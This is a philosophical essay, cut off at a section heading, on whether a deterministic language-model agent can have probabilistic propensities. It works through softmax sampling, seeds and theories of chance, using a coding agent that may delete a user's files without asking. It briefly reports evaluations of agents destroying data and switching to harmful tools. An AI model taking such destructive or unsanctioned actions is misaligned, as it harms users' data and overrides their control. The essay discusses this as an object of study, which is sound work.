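# Can a deterministic AI system have probabilistic tendencies to act?

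## What the question asks about a learned system

A propensity is a system's tendency to perform an action, stated as a number from 0 to 1. AI developers publish such numbers for language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. For example, OpenAI tested whether its coding agent GPT-5.3-Codex avoids destroying data when a user gives it a harmless-sounding instruction such as "clean the folder". The avoidance score rose from 66% to 76% and then to 88%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

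Many readers will take the 12% to mean that the agent has a 12% tendency to do damage when it receives such an instruction. But the agent is a computer program, and such a program appears to be deterministic. A system is deterministic if its complete state at one time, together with its laws or program, allows exactly one continuation. If the agent's state already determines whether it will wipe the folder, then the damage was either certain or impossible on each occasion, and it is hard to see what the 12% is a probability of.

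In a hand-written program, one could find the line that makes a random choice and read the probability from it. A language model has no such line for an action like deleting files. Its behaviour is learned and comes from weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusted gradually until the outputs were good enough. To find where a probability could enter, one has to trace how the model's weights lead to an action.

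### From scores to an action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a prompt (the text so far, including instructions and the results of earlier actions) and computes one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that this step is deterministic. The same weights and the same text give the same scores.

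A score can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here *z_v* is the score of token *v*, the sum runs over all tokens *u*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that is not part of the weights. The lower the temperature, the wider the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

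Separate software called the sampler then picks one token from this distribution. Aboulalaâ compares this step to throwing a dart at a line of length 1. Each token has a piece of the line as long as its probability, and the dart is equally likely to hit any point. The sampler picks the token whose piece the dart hits. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

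Suppose an agent tidying a user's disk must either ask before deleting a file or delete it at once. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a single token stands for each action, that all other tokens have negligible scores, and that asking scores 2 and deleting scores 1. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.389 and 2.718, so the probability of asking is 7.389/10.107, or 0.731, and that of deleting is 0.269. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4 and 2, and the probabilities become 0.881 and 0.119. As the temperature approaches zero, the probabilities approach 1 and 0. This limit is greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random.

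Other settings have effects just as large. Under nucleus sampling, the sampler keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach some threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 at temperature 1, the asking token alone reaches the threshold, so the agent is certain to ask. According to Aboulalaâ, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set the temperature to 1 by default, while DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.95. With DeepSeek's settings, the example agent would ask with probability 0.841. Aboulalaâ also notes that several leading models now accept only their default settings. For those models the sampler is in effect part of the product, and a user who speaks of "the model" probably means the weights and the sampler together.

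The random draw that selects an action usually comes from a pseudo-random generator, which computes its whole sequence of numbers from a starting number, the seed. Suppose that at temperature 1 the agent asks if a draw between 0 and 1 falls below 0.731 and deletes the file otherwise. If the seed yields a draw of 0.80, the agent deletes the file. At temperature 0.5 the threshold rises to 0.881, so the same draw makes the agent ask. Given the seed, the probability of asking is therefore 0 at temperature 1 and 1 at temperature 0.5, rather than the softmax values of 0.731 and 0.881.

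Which action a seed leads to also depends on details that don't affect the softmax probabilities. If the programmer had put the deleting piece first, from 0 to 0.269, a draw of 0.80 at temperature 1 would have made the agent ask. Much modern software instead adds independent random noise to each score and takes the highest total. Aboulalaâ shows that this method gives exactly the same probabilities. Two programs can therefore both give asking a probability of 0.731 and still take opposite actions with the same seed.

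Real agents rarely act in a single token. A command of three tokens, each with probability 0.8 given the ones before it, has probability 0.512. The probability of asking is the sum of the probabilities of every wording that counts as asking, and somebody has to decide which wordings count. The example of the one-token agent leaves out these complications, but the puzzle about the seed is the same for a long transcript.

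### Five configurations

The question "How probable is it that the agent asks?" is incomplete until one specifies a configuration, which is what one holds fixed when predicting an action while the rest may vary. Five configurations matter for a language model.

| Configuration | What it leaves open | Probability of asking in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | Prompt, settings and draw | None, until someone assigns weights to situations |
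| The weights with prompt and settings | The draw | 0.731 at temperature 1, 0.881 at 0.5, 1 under greedy decoding |
| These with the seed | Any variation in how the machine computes the scores | 0 at temperature 1, 1 at 0.5, if the scores come out the same |
| These with the machine's full running state | Whatever reaches the machine from outside, and any physical fault | 0 or 1 for the next token, if the machine works as designed |
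| The complete physical state of the world | Nothing, if physics is deterministic | 0 or 1, or some chance in between if physics is indeterministic |

The weights alone do not determine a rate of behaviour, because without a prompt there are no scores. One can calculate a rate by averaging over prompts. Suppose nine files in ten give scores of 2 for asking and 1 for deleting, and the tenth gives the reverse. At temperature 1, the agent then asks in 68.5% of cases on average. If the two kinds of file are equally common, the figure is 50%, even though the weights are the same. The average depends on the reference distribution, which is how much weight each situation gets when calculating the rate.

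Fixing the prompt and the settings gives 0.731 with no averaging, and this is where most people would look for the agent's propensity. The softmax output has the form of a probability, but that settles little. The usual mathematical theory, which Kolmogorov published in 1933, requires only that probabilities are never negative, that the whole has probability 1, and that the probabilities of exclusive outcomes add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that lengths and masses also meet these conditions when scaled to a total of 1. So does the rule that gives every true sentence the value 1 and every false one the value 0, which is in effect what the agent has once the seed is fixed. The entry therefore adds a requirement of non-triviality, which is that an account of probability must at least allow values strictly between 0 and 1. The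 softmax figures are such values, but the formula doesn't specify what they are probabilities of.

Training does not give a model's output probabilities an obvious meaning either. Aboulalaâ reads a token probability of 0.7 as an estimate of how frequently that token occurs in such a context, and warns against treating it as a degree of belief in a proposition. Even the frequency reading fits an agent poorly. After the initial training on text, developers train the model further, which shifts the distribution towards outputs that earn a high reward. The probability then no longer estimates how often a token occurs in a body of text.

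On an ideal machine, adding the seed to the stated inputs fixes the output. In practice, outputs sometimes vary even when the stated inputs and settings are the same. This is implementation nondeterminism, and it does not imply that the physics is indeterministic. The stated inputs may omit parts of the machine's full running state that affected the calculation, such as the contents of memory or the order in which the processors carry out their operations. If the scores shift very slightly between runs, a draw of 0.80 will still fall well inside the deleting piece, but a draw of 0.7310, which is at the boundary, could fall on either side.

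Even the full running state covers only the machine, not the inputs that may still reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of a woman who stays outside a little longer because a bright star has caught her eye. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix her action, because the starlight had not yet entered the solar system. Similarly, an agent's state at the start of a long task does not by itself fix its later actions if a user's message arrives halfway through. To fix everything that will happen, the state must also include anything outside the machine that could reach it.

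That is why philosophers usually state determinism as a claim about the world as a whole, and whether the world is deterministic is unsettled. According to the same entry, whether quantum mechanics is indeterministic, as it is reputed to be, depends on the interpretation. The theory's basic equation is deterministic, and on the many-worlds interpretation the quantum state always follows it. David Bohm's 1952 version, which gives every particle a definite position at all times, is also deterministic. On interpretations in which measurement makes the quantum state collapse at random, physics is indeterministic.

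Indeterminism of that sort would not by itself make the probability of asking 0.731. Once the draw of 0.80 is in memory, the agent at temperature 1 will ask only if a random disturbance flips a stored bit or corrupts a step of the calculation. Engineers design hardware to make this rare, so the probability of asking would be tiny. The probability given the complete physical state of the world and the probability given the weights, prompt and settings can therefore both be non-trivial, meaning strictly between 0 and 1, and the two numbers need not be related.

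Determinism is also distinct from predictability, although Laplace's picture of an intelligence that calculates the whole future conflates the two. A deterministic system can be impossible for anyone inside the world to predict, because tiny initial differences grow too fast or the calculation takes too long. An indeterministic system may still be easy to predict for most purposes. An evaluator's failure to predict what an agent will do is therefore no evidence that the agent's state allows more than one action.

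### Chance and credence

Someone who says that the agent will ask with probability 0.731 may be describing the world or her own information. Chance, which philosophers also call physical or objective probability, is a feature of the world and doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Credence is degree of belief, and it is also called epistemic probability when it means the degree of belief that the evidence supports.

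Nobody disputes that an evaluator who does not know the seed can have a credence of 0.731 that the agent will ask. The dispute is over whether there is also an objective chance of 0.731 that the agent will ask, which would make her credence correct.

The standard account of how the two fit together comes from the philosopher David Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*. If you are sure that a coin about to be tossed has a 50% chance of heads, you should believe to degree 50% that it will land heads. You should go on doing so even after hearing that it landed heads in 86 of the last 100 tosses, provided you somehow remain sure of the chance, because past results bear on the next toss only by way of what they tell you about the chance. Lewis turned this into a rule, the Principal Principle:

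$$C(A \mid X \wedge E) = x$$

*C* is any reasonable credence before the evidence comes in, *A* is the outcome, *X* is the proposition that the chance of *A* at a certain time is *x*, and *E* is any further evidence that is compatible with *X* and admissible at that time. Credence in an outcome should match its known chance, unless one has evidence that bypasses the chance, such as a report from a witness who saw the coin land. Someone unsure about the chance should average the possible chances, weighted by her credence in each. Suppose the chance that the agent will ask is 0.731 at temperature 1 and 0.881 at temperature 0.5, and an evaluator has credence 0.6 that the temperature is 1 and 0.4 that it is 0.5. Her credence that the agent will ask should then be 0.791.

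An engineer who has read the seed and worked out the draw of 0.80 should be nearly certain that the agent will delete the file. Her evidence may be inadmissible, like the witness's, because it bypasses the chance of asking, which can still be 0.731. Or she may have discovered that the real chance of asking was 0 all along. The Principal Principle is compatible with both interpretations, and much of the disagreement over deterministic agents is about which is right.

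Lewis also made chance relative to a time. In his example, someone enters a labyrinth at eleven and tosses a coin at every fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42% at the entrance, fall to 26% after some bad turns, rise to 78% as she gets close, and reach 100% when she arrives. The agent's chance of asking changes in the same way if a physically random process supplies the seed. Before that process runs, the chance at temperature 1 may well be 0.731. Afterwards, with the draw at 0.80, it is practically 0. So a claim about chance should specify a time as well as a configuration, and evaluators rarely give either.

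### Propensities and five views of them

"Propensity" was a technical term in philosophy before it was used in AI. In 1957, Karl Popper proposed that a probability is a physical tendency, because he wanted to make sense of statements about single events in quantum mechanics, such as the probability that a particular radium atom decays within 1,600 years. This kind of tendency is a disposition, a property that a thing shows by what it would do in given circumstances, as glass shows its fragility by breaking when struck. Charles Sanders Peirce had said something similar of dice in 1910, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he placed the tendency in the die itself, while Popper placed it in the whole set-up, including the way the die is thrown. In Popper's early version, a probability *p* is the propensity of a repeatable set-up to produce an outcome with a relative frequency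 that approaches *p* as the repetitions continue indefinitely.

Peirce's account would place the agent's propensity in its weights, while Popper's would place it in the weights, prompt, settings and sampler together. To repeat this set-up, one must decide whether the seed is part of it or may vary between trials, and Popper's definition does not settle this by itself. If each run uses a fresh seed, the share of runs in which the agent asks will settle near 0.731, but if every run uses the same seed, the agent will always take the same action.

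Later writers also disagreed about what the probability measures. On Popper's early account, a fair die has a very strong tendency to land on three in about a sixth of a long series of throws. Ronald Giere applied propensities to the single throw, so for him the die has a weak tendency, of strength one-sixth, to land on three this time. The long-run reading could be enough for a developer deciding whether to run the agent on a million disks, but the owner of one disk presumably wants the single-case reading.

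In AI evaluation, "propensity" has a looser meaning. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model's systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours, as opposed to its capabilities, which concern what it can do. The 2025 test *PropensityBench* separates the two by giving an agent a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same job and making the safe one fail repeatedly, to see whether the agent switches to the harmful one. *Propensity Inference* (2026) examines which features of an environment make unsanctioned actions more frequent.

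Such work usually produces a rate, and researchers can count outcomes without a theory of chance. One part of *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) calculates its rate from 24 scenario conditions with 20 samples each. Within a condition, the prompt stays the same and the draw varies. An average across conditions also varies the prompt, so one published figure can combine both kinds of variation. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object to single summary figures because they depend on the benchmark's mixture of situations. Their measure places a model on a scale of, say, risk aversion, where values can be negative, so their "propensity" is not a probability.

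We need a theory to explain what a figure such as 0.731 describes in a system whose complete state already fixes its action. There are five main answers. The first is that a propensity strictly between 0 and 1 requires physical indeterminism, so an agent has one only if the laws of nature leave both actions open. The second is that chance exists at the level of agents and their options, because a description at that level can leave open what a more detailed description of the same machine settles. The third bases chance on facts that are compatible with determinism, either dynamics that turn a wide range of starting states into stable proportions of outcomes or the overall pattern of events. The fourth is that the figure measures the uncertainty of a predictor who lacks some of the facts that fix the action, or who has them but hasn't yet done the calculation. The fifth is that a propensity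 is the share of situations, under a stated reference distribution, in which the system performs the action.

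## The view that non-trivial propensities need physical indeterminism

Suppose the file-deleting agent runs at temperature 1, with a seed in memory that yields a draw of 0.80. The softmax function gives asking a probability of 0.731, but the draw leads the agent to delete the file. According to the view that non-trivial propensities need physical indeterminism, if the world is deterministic, the agent never had a propensity of 0.731 to ask. Its propensity to ask was 0 and its propensity to delete was 1, even before anyone started the program.

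Philosophers call this position incompatibilism about chance, and they call its opponents compatibilists. Popper, who proposed that probabilities are physical tendencies, wrote in 1982 that "objective physical probabilities are incompatible with determinism". Lewis agreed. He argued that if a coin's chance of heads is 0 or 1, it can't also be 50%, and he said of reconciling chance with determinism that "it can't be done". Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, quotes both and objects that philosophers have often assumed the incompatibility without arguing for it.

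Coin tossing shows why defenders of this view thought it needed no argument. The statistician Persi Diaconis had a machine built that tosses a coin in exactly the same way each time, and the coin always lands the same way up. If physics is deterministic, a toss by hand differs only in that the force and angle vary and nobody measures them. Each toss still has only one possible outcome, so the 50% chance of heads seems to come from our ignorance.

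But physicists have long used non-trivial probabilities in a theory whose basic laws are deterministic. Classical statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of heat and gases by the motion of very many particles, and Glynn points out that its predictions and explanations depend on probabilities. This makes those probabilities good candidates for objective chances, so an incompatibilist needs to explain why they don't qualify.

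### What a chance has to do

Schaffer's *Deterministic Chance?* (2007) gives such an account. The axioms of probability don't settle which function gives the chances, because the softmax figures satisfy them and so does the trivial function, which assigns 1 to everything that happens and 0 to everything that doesn't. Schaffer therefore asks which function plays the role of chance, a role he defines by its connections to credence, possibility, time, intrinsicness, lawhood and causation. He argues that in a deterministic world a non-trivial function breaks the connections to credence, possibility and lawhood, while the trivial function keeps all six.

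Both sides can accept that chance is connected to time, intrinsicness and causation. The connection to time is that only future events are chancy. Eagle (2012) explains in *Is the Past a Matter of Chance?* that once an event has either happened or failed to happen, its chance is 1 or 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* derives this from the Principal Principle, since what has already happened is admissible evidence. A compatibilist can accept that chances change in this way and say that the agent's chance of asking is 0.731 until it acts and 0 or 1 afterwards.

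Intrinsicness means that the chances should stay the same if you repeat an experiment exactly. Bradley (2017), in *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?*, discusses a biased coin that would behave differently in the Moon's weaker gravity, which suggests that an exact repetition must duplicate the whole set-up and not just the coin. If the agent's set-up consists of the weights, prompt and settings, the softmax probability meets this condition because it is 0.731 on every repetition. The trivial function can give 0 on one repetition and 1 on another if the seeds differ, so its defenders must count the seed as part of the set-up.

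The causal connection requires that when a cause produces its effect by a chancy process, the effect has a chance above 0 between the cause and the effect. The softmax value for deleting is 0.269 between the prompt and the deletion, so this condition also holds.

### The argument from credence

Schaffer's argument, as Glynn sets it out, applies the Principal Principle to the most complete evidence that anyone could have at a time *t*. Let *H* be the entire history of the world up to *t*, and *L* the laws of nature. Lewis counted both as generally admissible, since facts about the past and the laws normally bear on an outcome by way of its chance. He also held that *H* and *L* together entail what the chances at *t* are. A separate statement of the chance then adds nothing to the evidence, and the principle reduces to

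$$C(A \mid H \wedge L) = Ch_t(A)$$

where *Ch_t(A)* is the chance of *A* at *t*. In a deterministic world, *H* and *L* entail either that *A* happens or that it doesn't. A reasonable person gives credence 1 to what her evidence entails and credence 0 to what it rules out. The left-hand side is therefore 1 or 0, and so is the chance.

For the agent, let *A* be the proposition that it asks, and let *t* be a moment when the seed is in memory but the program hasn't used it yet. The history up to *t* includes the weights, the prompt, the temperature, the seed and anything on its way to the machine from outside. Someone who knew this history and the laws by which the hardware runs the program could calculate the draw of 0.80, see that it exceeds 0.731 and conclude that the agent will delete the file. Her credence that it will ask should therefore be 0. But if the chance of asking were 0.731, the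 Principal Principle would require her to have a credence of 0.731 on the same evidence, and she can't have both credences.

On Lewis's view of admissibility, the engineer who reads the seed has also discovered that the chance of asking was 0, because the seed is a fact about the past and therefore admissible. A compatibilist who wants to keep the 0.731 has to explain why a number already in the machine's memory should count as inadmissible. Glynn avoids this problem by making chances relative to a level of description. Rejecting the Principal Principle altogether would be hard to defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even those who want to amend it regard it as an extremely good approximation to the truth.

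The argument also applies before the seed exists. In a deterministic world, earlier states fixed whatever process produced the seed, so the chance of asking was also 0 a day or a century earlier. In Lewis's labyrinth, the chance of reaching the centre would be 0 throughout or 1 throughout.

If physics is indeterministic, the view allows the agent a non-trivial propensity, but only until a physically random process has produced the number that the agent samples with. Suppose two agents have the same weights, prompt and settings. One gets its seed from a quantum device at nine o'clock and reaches the file at half past nine, while the other gets a fresh quantum number for each token. On this view, their propensities would differ for that half hour, and no test of their outputs would show the difference.

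### The arguments from possibility and law

An event with some chance of happening is surely possible. Schaffer makes this precise with his Realization Principle. If *p* has a chance above 0 at a certain time, then *p* is true in some possible world with the same laws and the same history up to that time.

Suppose again that the agent's chance of asking is 0.731 while the seed is in memory. There must then be a possible world with the same laws of nature and the same past, including the same seed, in which the agent asks. If the laws are deterministic, there is no such world, because the laws and the past allow only the deletion. So the chance of asking is 0 and the chance of deleting is 1. This argument doesn't rely on belief or evidence, so a compatibilist can't answer it by changing which evidence counts as admissible.

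Bradley argues in the other direction, from chance to indeterminism. If asking and deleting both have some chance, then two worlds can have the same laws and the same history up to now, while the agent asks in one and deletes in the other. That is what it means for the world to be indeterministic. He also notes that the argument has a weak point, because philosophers who connect chance with possibility haven't agreed on which kind of possibility they mean.

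In *Deterministic Chance*, Eagle (2011) accepts the informal idea behind each of Schaffer's principles but objects to the formal versions, which he thinks make incompatibilism almost irresistible. The informal idea behind the principle at issue is that an event with some chance of happening must be compatible with the circumstances. Schaffer's formal version takes the circumstances to be the entire history of the world. Under determinism, that history and the laws of nature allow only one outcome, so no other outcome can have any chance.

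Eagle prefers to connect chance with what a thing can do. He proposes that something has a chance above 0 if and only if it can happen, and that what can happen depends on which facts the speaker holds fixed. The agent can ask if the speaker holds only its weights and the prompt fixed, but not if the speaker also holds the seed fixed. Both claims are objective, because whether an action is consistent with a given set of facts doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Eagle's proposal makes the choice of which facts to hold fixed part of the meaning of a chance claim, while Schaffer's principle permits only one choice, the complete physical state of the world.

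Eagle also tries a simpler reading, on which a thing can do something if doing it is consistent with the thing's own state and its immediate surroundings. In Newtonian physics, this reading allows non-trivial chances even if the world is deterministic. The theory sets no upper limit on speed, so an influence from far away could always arrive in time to change the outcome, and the local facts alone don't fix what happens. This doesn't help much with the file-deleting agent, because the seed is inside the machine, so the machine's local state already rules out asking unless something interferes.

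Schaffer's third argument uses his Lawful Magnitude Principle, which requires that the history of the world and its laws entail the values of the chances. He writes that "laws at deterministic worlds do not project chances". Those laws determine outcomes, and the only chances one can derive from them are 1 for what will happen and 0 for what won't.

One might reply that the agent's program, which is the nearest thing the agent has to a law, calculates the number 0.731 every time it processes the prompt. But in a deterministic machine this number is only a threshold for the draw. To derive a chance of 0.731 from it, one must also assume that the draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the basic laws of a deterministic world do not imply this. Glynn replies that sciences such as genetics have probabilistic laws of their own, whatever the basic laws are like.

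Schaffer's three arguments all depend on holding fixed the laws and the complete history, which is the step that removes the non-trivial probability. Someone who thinks that a chance can belong to a less complete configuration will reject all three for the same reason, so they should not be counted as independent evidence. The arguments do establish that no non-trivial chance belongs to the complete physical state of a deterministic world. The two sides disagree about whether that is the only configuration that has chances.

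Incompatibilists don't have to treat the 0.731 as a mere guess. Schaffer classifies the probabilities of statistical mechanics as epistemic chances, which are well-informed by science but not genuine chances. Bradley reports that Lewis called such figures "counterfeit chances", and that Aidan Lyon regards them as objective probabilities of a different kind, neither chance nor credence. Bradley wonders whether the dispute is merely verbal. For a developer it is partly verbal, since everyone agrees that 0.731 is the right figure to use when the seed is unknown. They still disagree about whether someone who reads the seed is correcting a mistake about the agent.

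### The argument from settled outcomes

In *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness*, Eagle (2019) says the debate about possibility has reached a stalemate. Compatibilists start from the probabilities that scientists use, call them chances, and conclude that the outcomes must be possible in some sense. Incompatibilists start from a strict sense of "possible" and conclude that the probabilities can't be chances. Since "possible" has several legitimate senses, neither side can show that the other is wrong, so Eagle offers the incompatibilist an argument that doesn't use the word.

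This view relies on the idea that a chancy outcome is not yet settled, meaning that later events can resolve it. An outcome can be settled but unknown, as when people arrive late to a meeting and don't know how a vote went. Being unsettled also differs from being vague. Whether a borderline shade counts as blue may have no clear answer, but later events wouldn't provide one.

The argument is that if there is a non-trivial chance that the agent asks, then it is not yet settled whether it will. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws settle everything about the future, including whether the agent asks. So in such a world, the agent has no non-trivial chance of asking.

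An appeal to levels of description seems weaker here than against the argument from possibility. If an evaluator describes the agent only by its weights and prompt, without the seed, that description is compatible with both actions, and in that sense both are possible. But the weights, prompt and seed together still determine what the agent will do.

Since the argument appears valid, a compatibilist has to reject one of its premises. She could deny that chancy outcomes are unsettled, but then she would have to say things like "it is already settled that the agent will delete the file, but there is still some chance that it won't". Eagle thinks this sounds contradictory.

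The alternative is to deny that determinism settles the future, which sounds worse but is possible on some theories of laws. On reductionist theories, the laws of nature are just patterns in everything that ever happens, including future events. If part of the pattern is still to come, the laws may not be settled yet, even if they turn out to be deterministic. The past and the laws would still entail the future, but because the laws are unsettled, what they entail could be too. This option isn't available on theories where laws govern events independently of the pattern, because the laws stay the same however the future turns out. Eagle concludes that most compatibilists should probably deny that determinism settles the future, but adds that if this is their best option, people who are neutral may do better to accept incompatibilism.

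Even for a reductionist, the way out seems not to show that the agent has a 0.731 chance of asking. The seed yields a draw of 0.80, which is greater than 0.731, and no future event can change that arithmetic. Unsettled laws could leave open only whether the hardware will keep carrying out the arithmetic as it always has. If that is unsettled, the outcome is too, and Eagle's argument against non-trivial chances fails. But the doubt about the hardware would be the same if the threshold were 0.2 or 0.9, so it gives no reason to think that the chance of asking is 0.731.

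### A learning agent that uses randomness

The case for the view has so far been about what a deterministic agent lacks, not what an agent would gain if its actions were physically undetermined. The physicist Hans Briegel and the philosopher Thomas Müller try to fill this gap. They argue that we should understand agency in terms of real randomness, and they support this claim with a design for a learning agent.

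They ask what it takes for an event to be due to an agent, as when we say that a cat pushed a book off the table, and they set up the problem as a dilemma. Suppose first that the world is deterministic. Then the state of the world thousands of years before the cat was born fixed that the book would fall. The cat's body took part in the process only as a cogwheel takes part in the working of a machine, so the fall was at best the cat's doing in a loose sense. This reasoning draws on Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument of 1983. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past. Neither of these is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either.

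If the world is indeterministic and the book's fall was not fixed in advance, then it seems to have happened by chance, and what happens by chance is not due to the cat. Van Inwagen (2000) illustrates this difficulty with a replay argument, in which God returns the world to exactly the state it was in just before the event and lets it run again, *n* times in all. If the event occurs in *n⁺* of the runs, its probability given that state is roughly *n⁺/n*. But the agent was exactly the same at the start of every run, so chance seems to settle whether the event occurs.

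The replay argument can be applied to the file-deleting agent by imagining that God returns the world 1,000 times to the moment before the draw. If an undetermined physical process supplies the draw, the agent will ask in about 731 of the replays. If the draw comes from a seed in a deterministic world, the agent will delete the file in all 1,000, because each replay restores the same seed. On the incompatibilist view, an agent's propensity to perform an action is the share of exact replays in which it does so. An evaluator who runs the same prompt 1,000 times is not producing exact replays, because she changes the seed between runs.

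Briegel and Müller leave determinism aside because they know of no successful rebuttal of the consequence argument and think physics gives excellent reasons to believe that the world is indeterministic. The second claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics account for the same experiments. Their claim that quantum events can have large effects is better supported. Some online casinos use quantum devices to deal cards, so the path of a single photon can determine whether a player wins.

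Briegel and Müller must still answer the objection that randomness can only harm an agent. In a standard account of rational choice, an agent lists its options, gives each a value and takes the best one. A random step in this procedure could only make the agent choose something worse, except when it breaks ties or perhaps samples the options to consider. Briegel and Müller reply that randomness is often useful in nature. Molecules drift at random inside a cell, yet the cell builds proteins efficiently. An animal that dodges unpredictably is harder for a predator to catch. They then describe an agent whose choices depend on randomness throughout.

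The design is projective simulation, which Briegel introduced in 2012. The agent's memory is a network of clips, which are fragments of experience such as a thing it has perceived or an action it has taken. Edges connect the clips, and each edge has a strength *h*. When the agent perceives something, the matching clip becomes active. The activity then hops at random from clip to clip until it reaches an action, which the agent performs. The probability of hopping from clip *i* to clip *j* is proportional to the strength of the edge between them:

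$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{h_{ij}}{\sum_k h_{ik}}$$

The sum runs over all the clips to which the activity could hop next. Every edge starts with a strength of 1. After each action, the agent updates the strengths by the rule

$$h_{ij}^{\text{new}} = h_{ij} - \gamma\,(h_{ij} - 1) + \lambda$$

where *λ* is the reward, which only the edges on the path to the rewarded action receive, and *γ* is a rate of forgetting between 0 and 1, which pulls every strength back towards 1.

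Suppose the clip for an unfamiliar file has two edges, one to asking and one to deleting. Both have strength 1, so the agent asks with probability 1/2. Its user gives it a reward of 1 each time it asks and none when it deletes, and the agent forgets nothing. After one reward, the asking edge has strength 2 and the probability of asking is 2/3. The probability rises to 3/4 after two rewards and to 4/5 after three, when the strengths are 4 and 1.

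Forgetting makes a difference mainly in the long run. If *γ* is 0.1 and the three rewards come on consecutive trials, the strength of the asking edge reaches 3.71 and the probability of asking is 0.788. With further rewards the strength approaches a limit of 11, so the probability never exceeds 11/12, or about 0.917. The agent always keeps some tendency to try the other action, which is useful if the user later changes her mind about what to reward.

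In a fuller version of the design, the agent can reconsider before it acts. Each edge to an action has a tag that records whether the action earned a reward the last time the agent took it. If the random walk reaches an action with a bad tag, the agent can discard it and start the walk again. Suppose the edges to asking and deleting have strengths of 4 and 1, asking has a good tag, deleting has a bad one, and the agent can reconsider once. The agent then deletes only if the walk leads to deleting twice in a row, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so it asks with probability 0.96.

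Briegel and Müller base their answer to the replay argument on this. The random hops happen inside the agent's memory, and the agent's experience has shaped their odds. If the agent asks in 80% of replays, that rate reflects its past actions and their results. The random process is then part of how the agent decides, and they conclude that one can sensibly attribute even the individual outcomes of that process to the agent.

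The luck objection is harder to answer. Suppose the agent asks in one replay and deletes in another. Its memory, edge strengths and tags were the same in both, so nothing about the agent explains why it asked in one and deleted in the other. Briegel and Müller observe that this objection usually concerns people who consciously act for reasons, a far more complex matter than attributing an event to a cat or a robot. To attribute events to cats and robots, they rely on the structure of the memory.

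That seems to me only half an answer, if one may put it so bluntly about a careful proposal.

The agent's history explains why its probability of asking is 0.8 rather than 0.5, but not why it asked on this occasion. The history itself may also depend a lot on luck. Suppose two agents start out identical and have the same user, who rewards asking and deleting equally, by 1 each time. An agent that happens to ask in its first three trials then has a probability of 0.8 of asking, while one that happens to delete in all three has a probability of 0.2. Each of these histories has a probability of 1/4.

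Determinism wouldn't remove the difficulty, however. If a seed determines whether the agent asks or deletes, a low draw from that seed explains why the agent asked on this occasion. But the seed has no more to do with the agent's experience or goals than a photon does. If the photon's path is a matter of luck, then the agent's receiving that seed seems equally a matter of luck.

### Replacing the random source

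We can test how much physical randomness contributes by comparing two versions of the learning agent, one that takes its hops from an undetermined physical source and one that takes them from a good pseudo-random generator. If we train many copies of each in the same way, single runs will differ, as they would between two agents with physical sources. But the learned strengths will have practically the same distribution in both groups, because the update rule depends only on which hops occur and which actions earn rewards.

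The observed frequencies will match as well. If the strengths are fixed at 4 and 1 and each agent makes 10,000 decisions, the expected number of requests for permission with the physical source is 8,000, with a standard deviation of 40, so the count will almost always fall between 7,900 and 8,100. A good generator will produce counts in the same range for nearly every seed.

Suppose we record every number that the physical source supplies to one agent, and feed the recording to a second agent that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs. The second agent will make the same hops, earn the same rewards and end with the same strengths. According to the incompatibilist, the first agent had a propensity of 0.8 to ask at each of its later decisions, while the second, if nothing else is undetermined, had a propensity of 0 or 1 every time. The agents' behavior doesn't reveal this difference,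 so one would have to inspect the source of the numbers to find it. Whether a deployed agent has such a physical source depends on how it was engineered.

Briegel and Müller would say that the second agent lacks an open future. On their view, only one action was possible at each decision, so the agent made no real difference to what happened and the action wasn't strictly its own. The learning agent doesn't establish this, since it learns and acts equally well with either source. Their only support is the consequence argument, which they endorse but don't set out to defend. Their stated aim is only to show that agency in an indeterministic world is a coherent idea, and the design is quite persuasive for that purpose. But it gives no independent reason to think that agency, or a non-trivial propensity, requires indeterminism.

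They do mention that physical randomness has a practical advantage for security. Some pseudo-random generators are unsafe for encryption because an attacker can work out what comes next. Someone who learns the agent's seed could predict each of its decisions in the same way, and wait until it is about to delete a file without asking. She couldn't do this with an undetermined source. But this advantage concerns what an adversary can find out, so a seed that nobody can ever discover would protect the agent just as well, even in a deterministic world.

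The test also creates a difficulty for incompatibilism. Bradley says that one job of chance is to explain the frequencies we observe. The incompatibilist can say that the agent with the physical source asked about 8,000 times in 10,000 because its chance of asking was 0.8 each time. For the agent with the generator, she can cite only the seed and the program. These explain every decision, but they don't explain why almost any other seed would also have led to about 8,000 requests. That regularity has something to do with the strengths of 4 and 1, which both agents share, and with how the generator spreads its numbers between 0 and 1.

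## The view that chance exists at the level of the agent

The learning agent with the physical random source and its twin with the recording have learned the same things, and both ask in about 80% of their decisions. These facts don't determine what either will do at the next file. On the view that chance exists at the level of the agent, the 80% is an objective chance relative to a description limited to these facts. The agent with the recording can therefore have an objective chance of asking even if it is deterministic in its smallest details.

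### Chances in the special sciences

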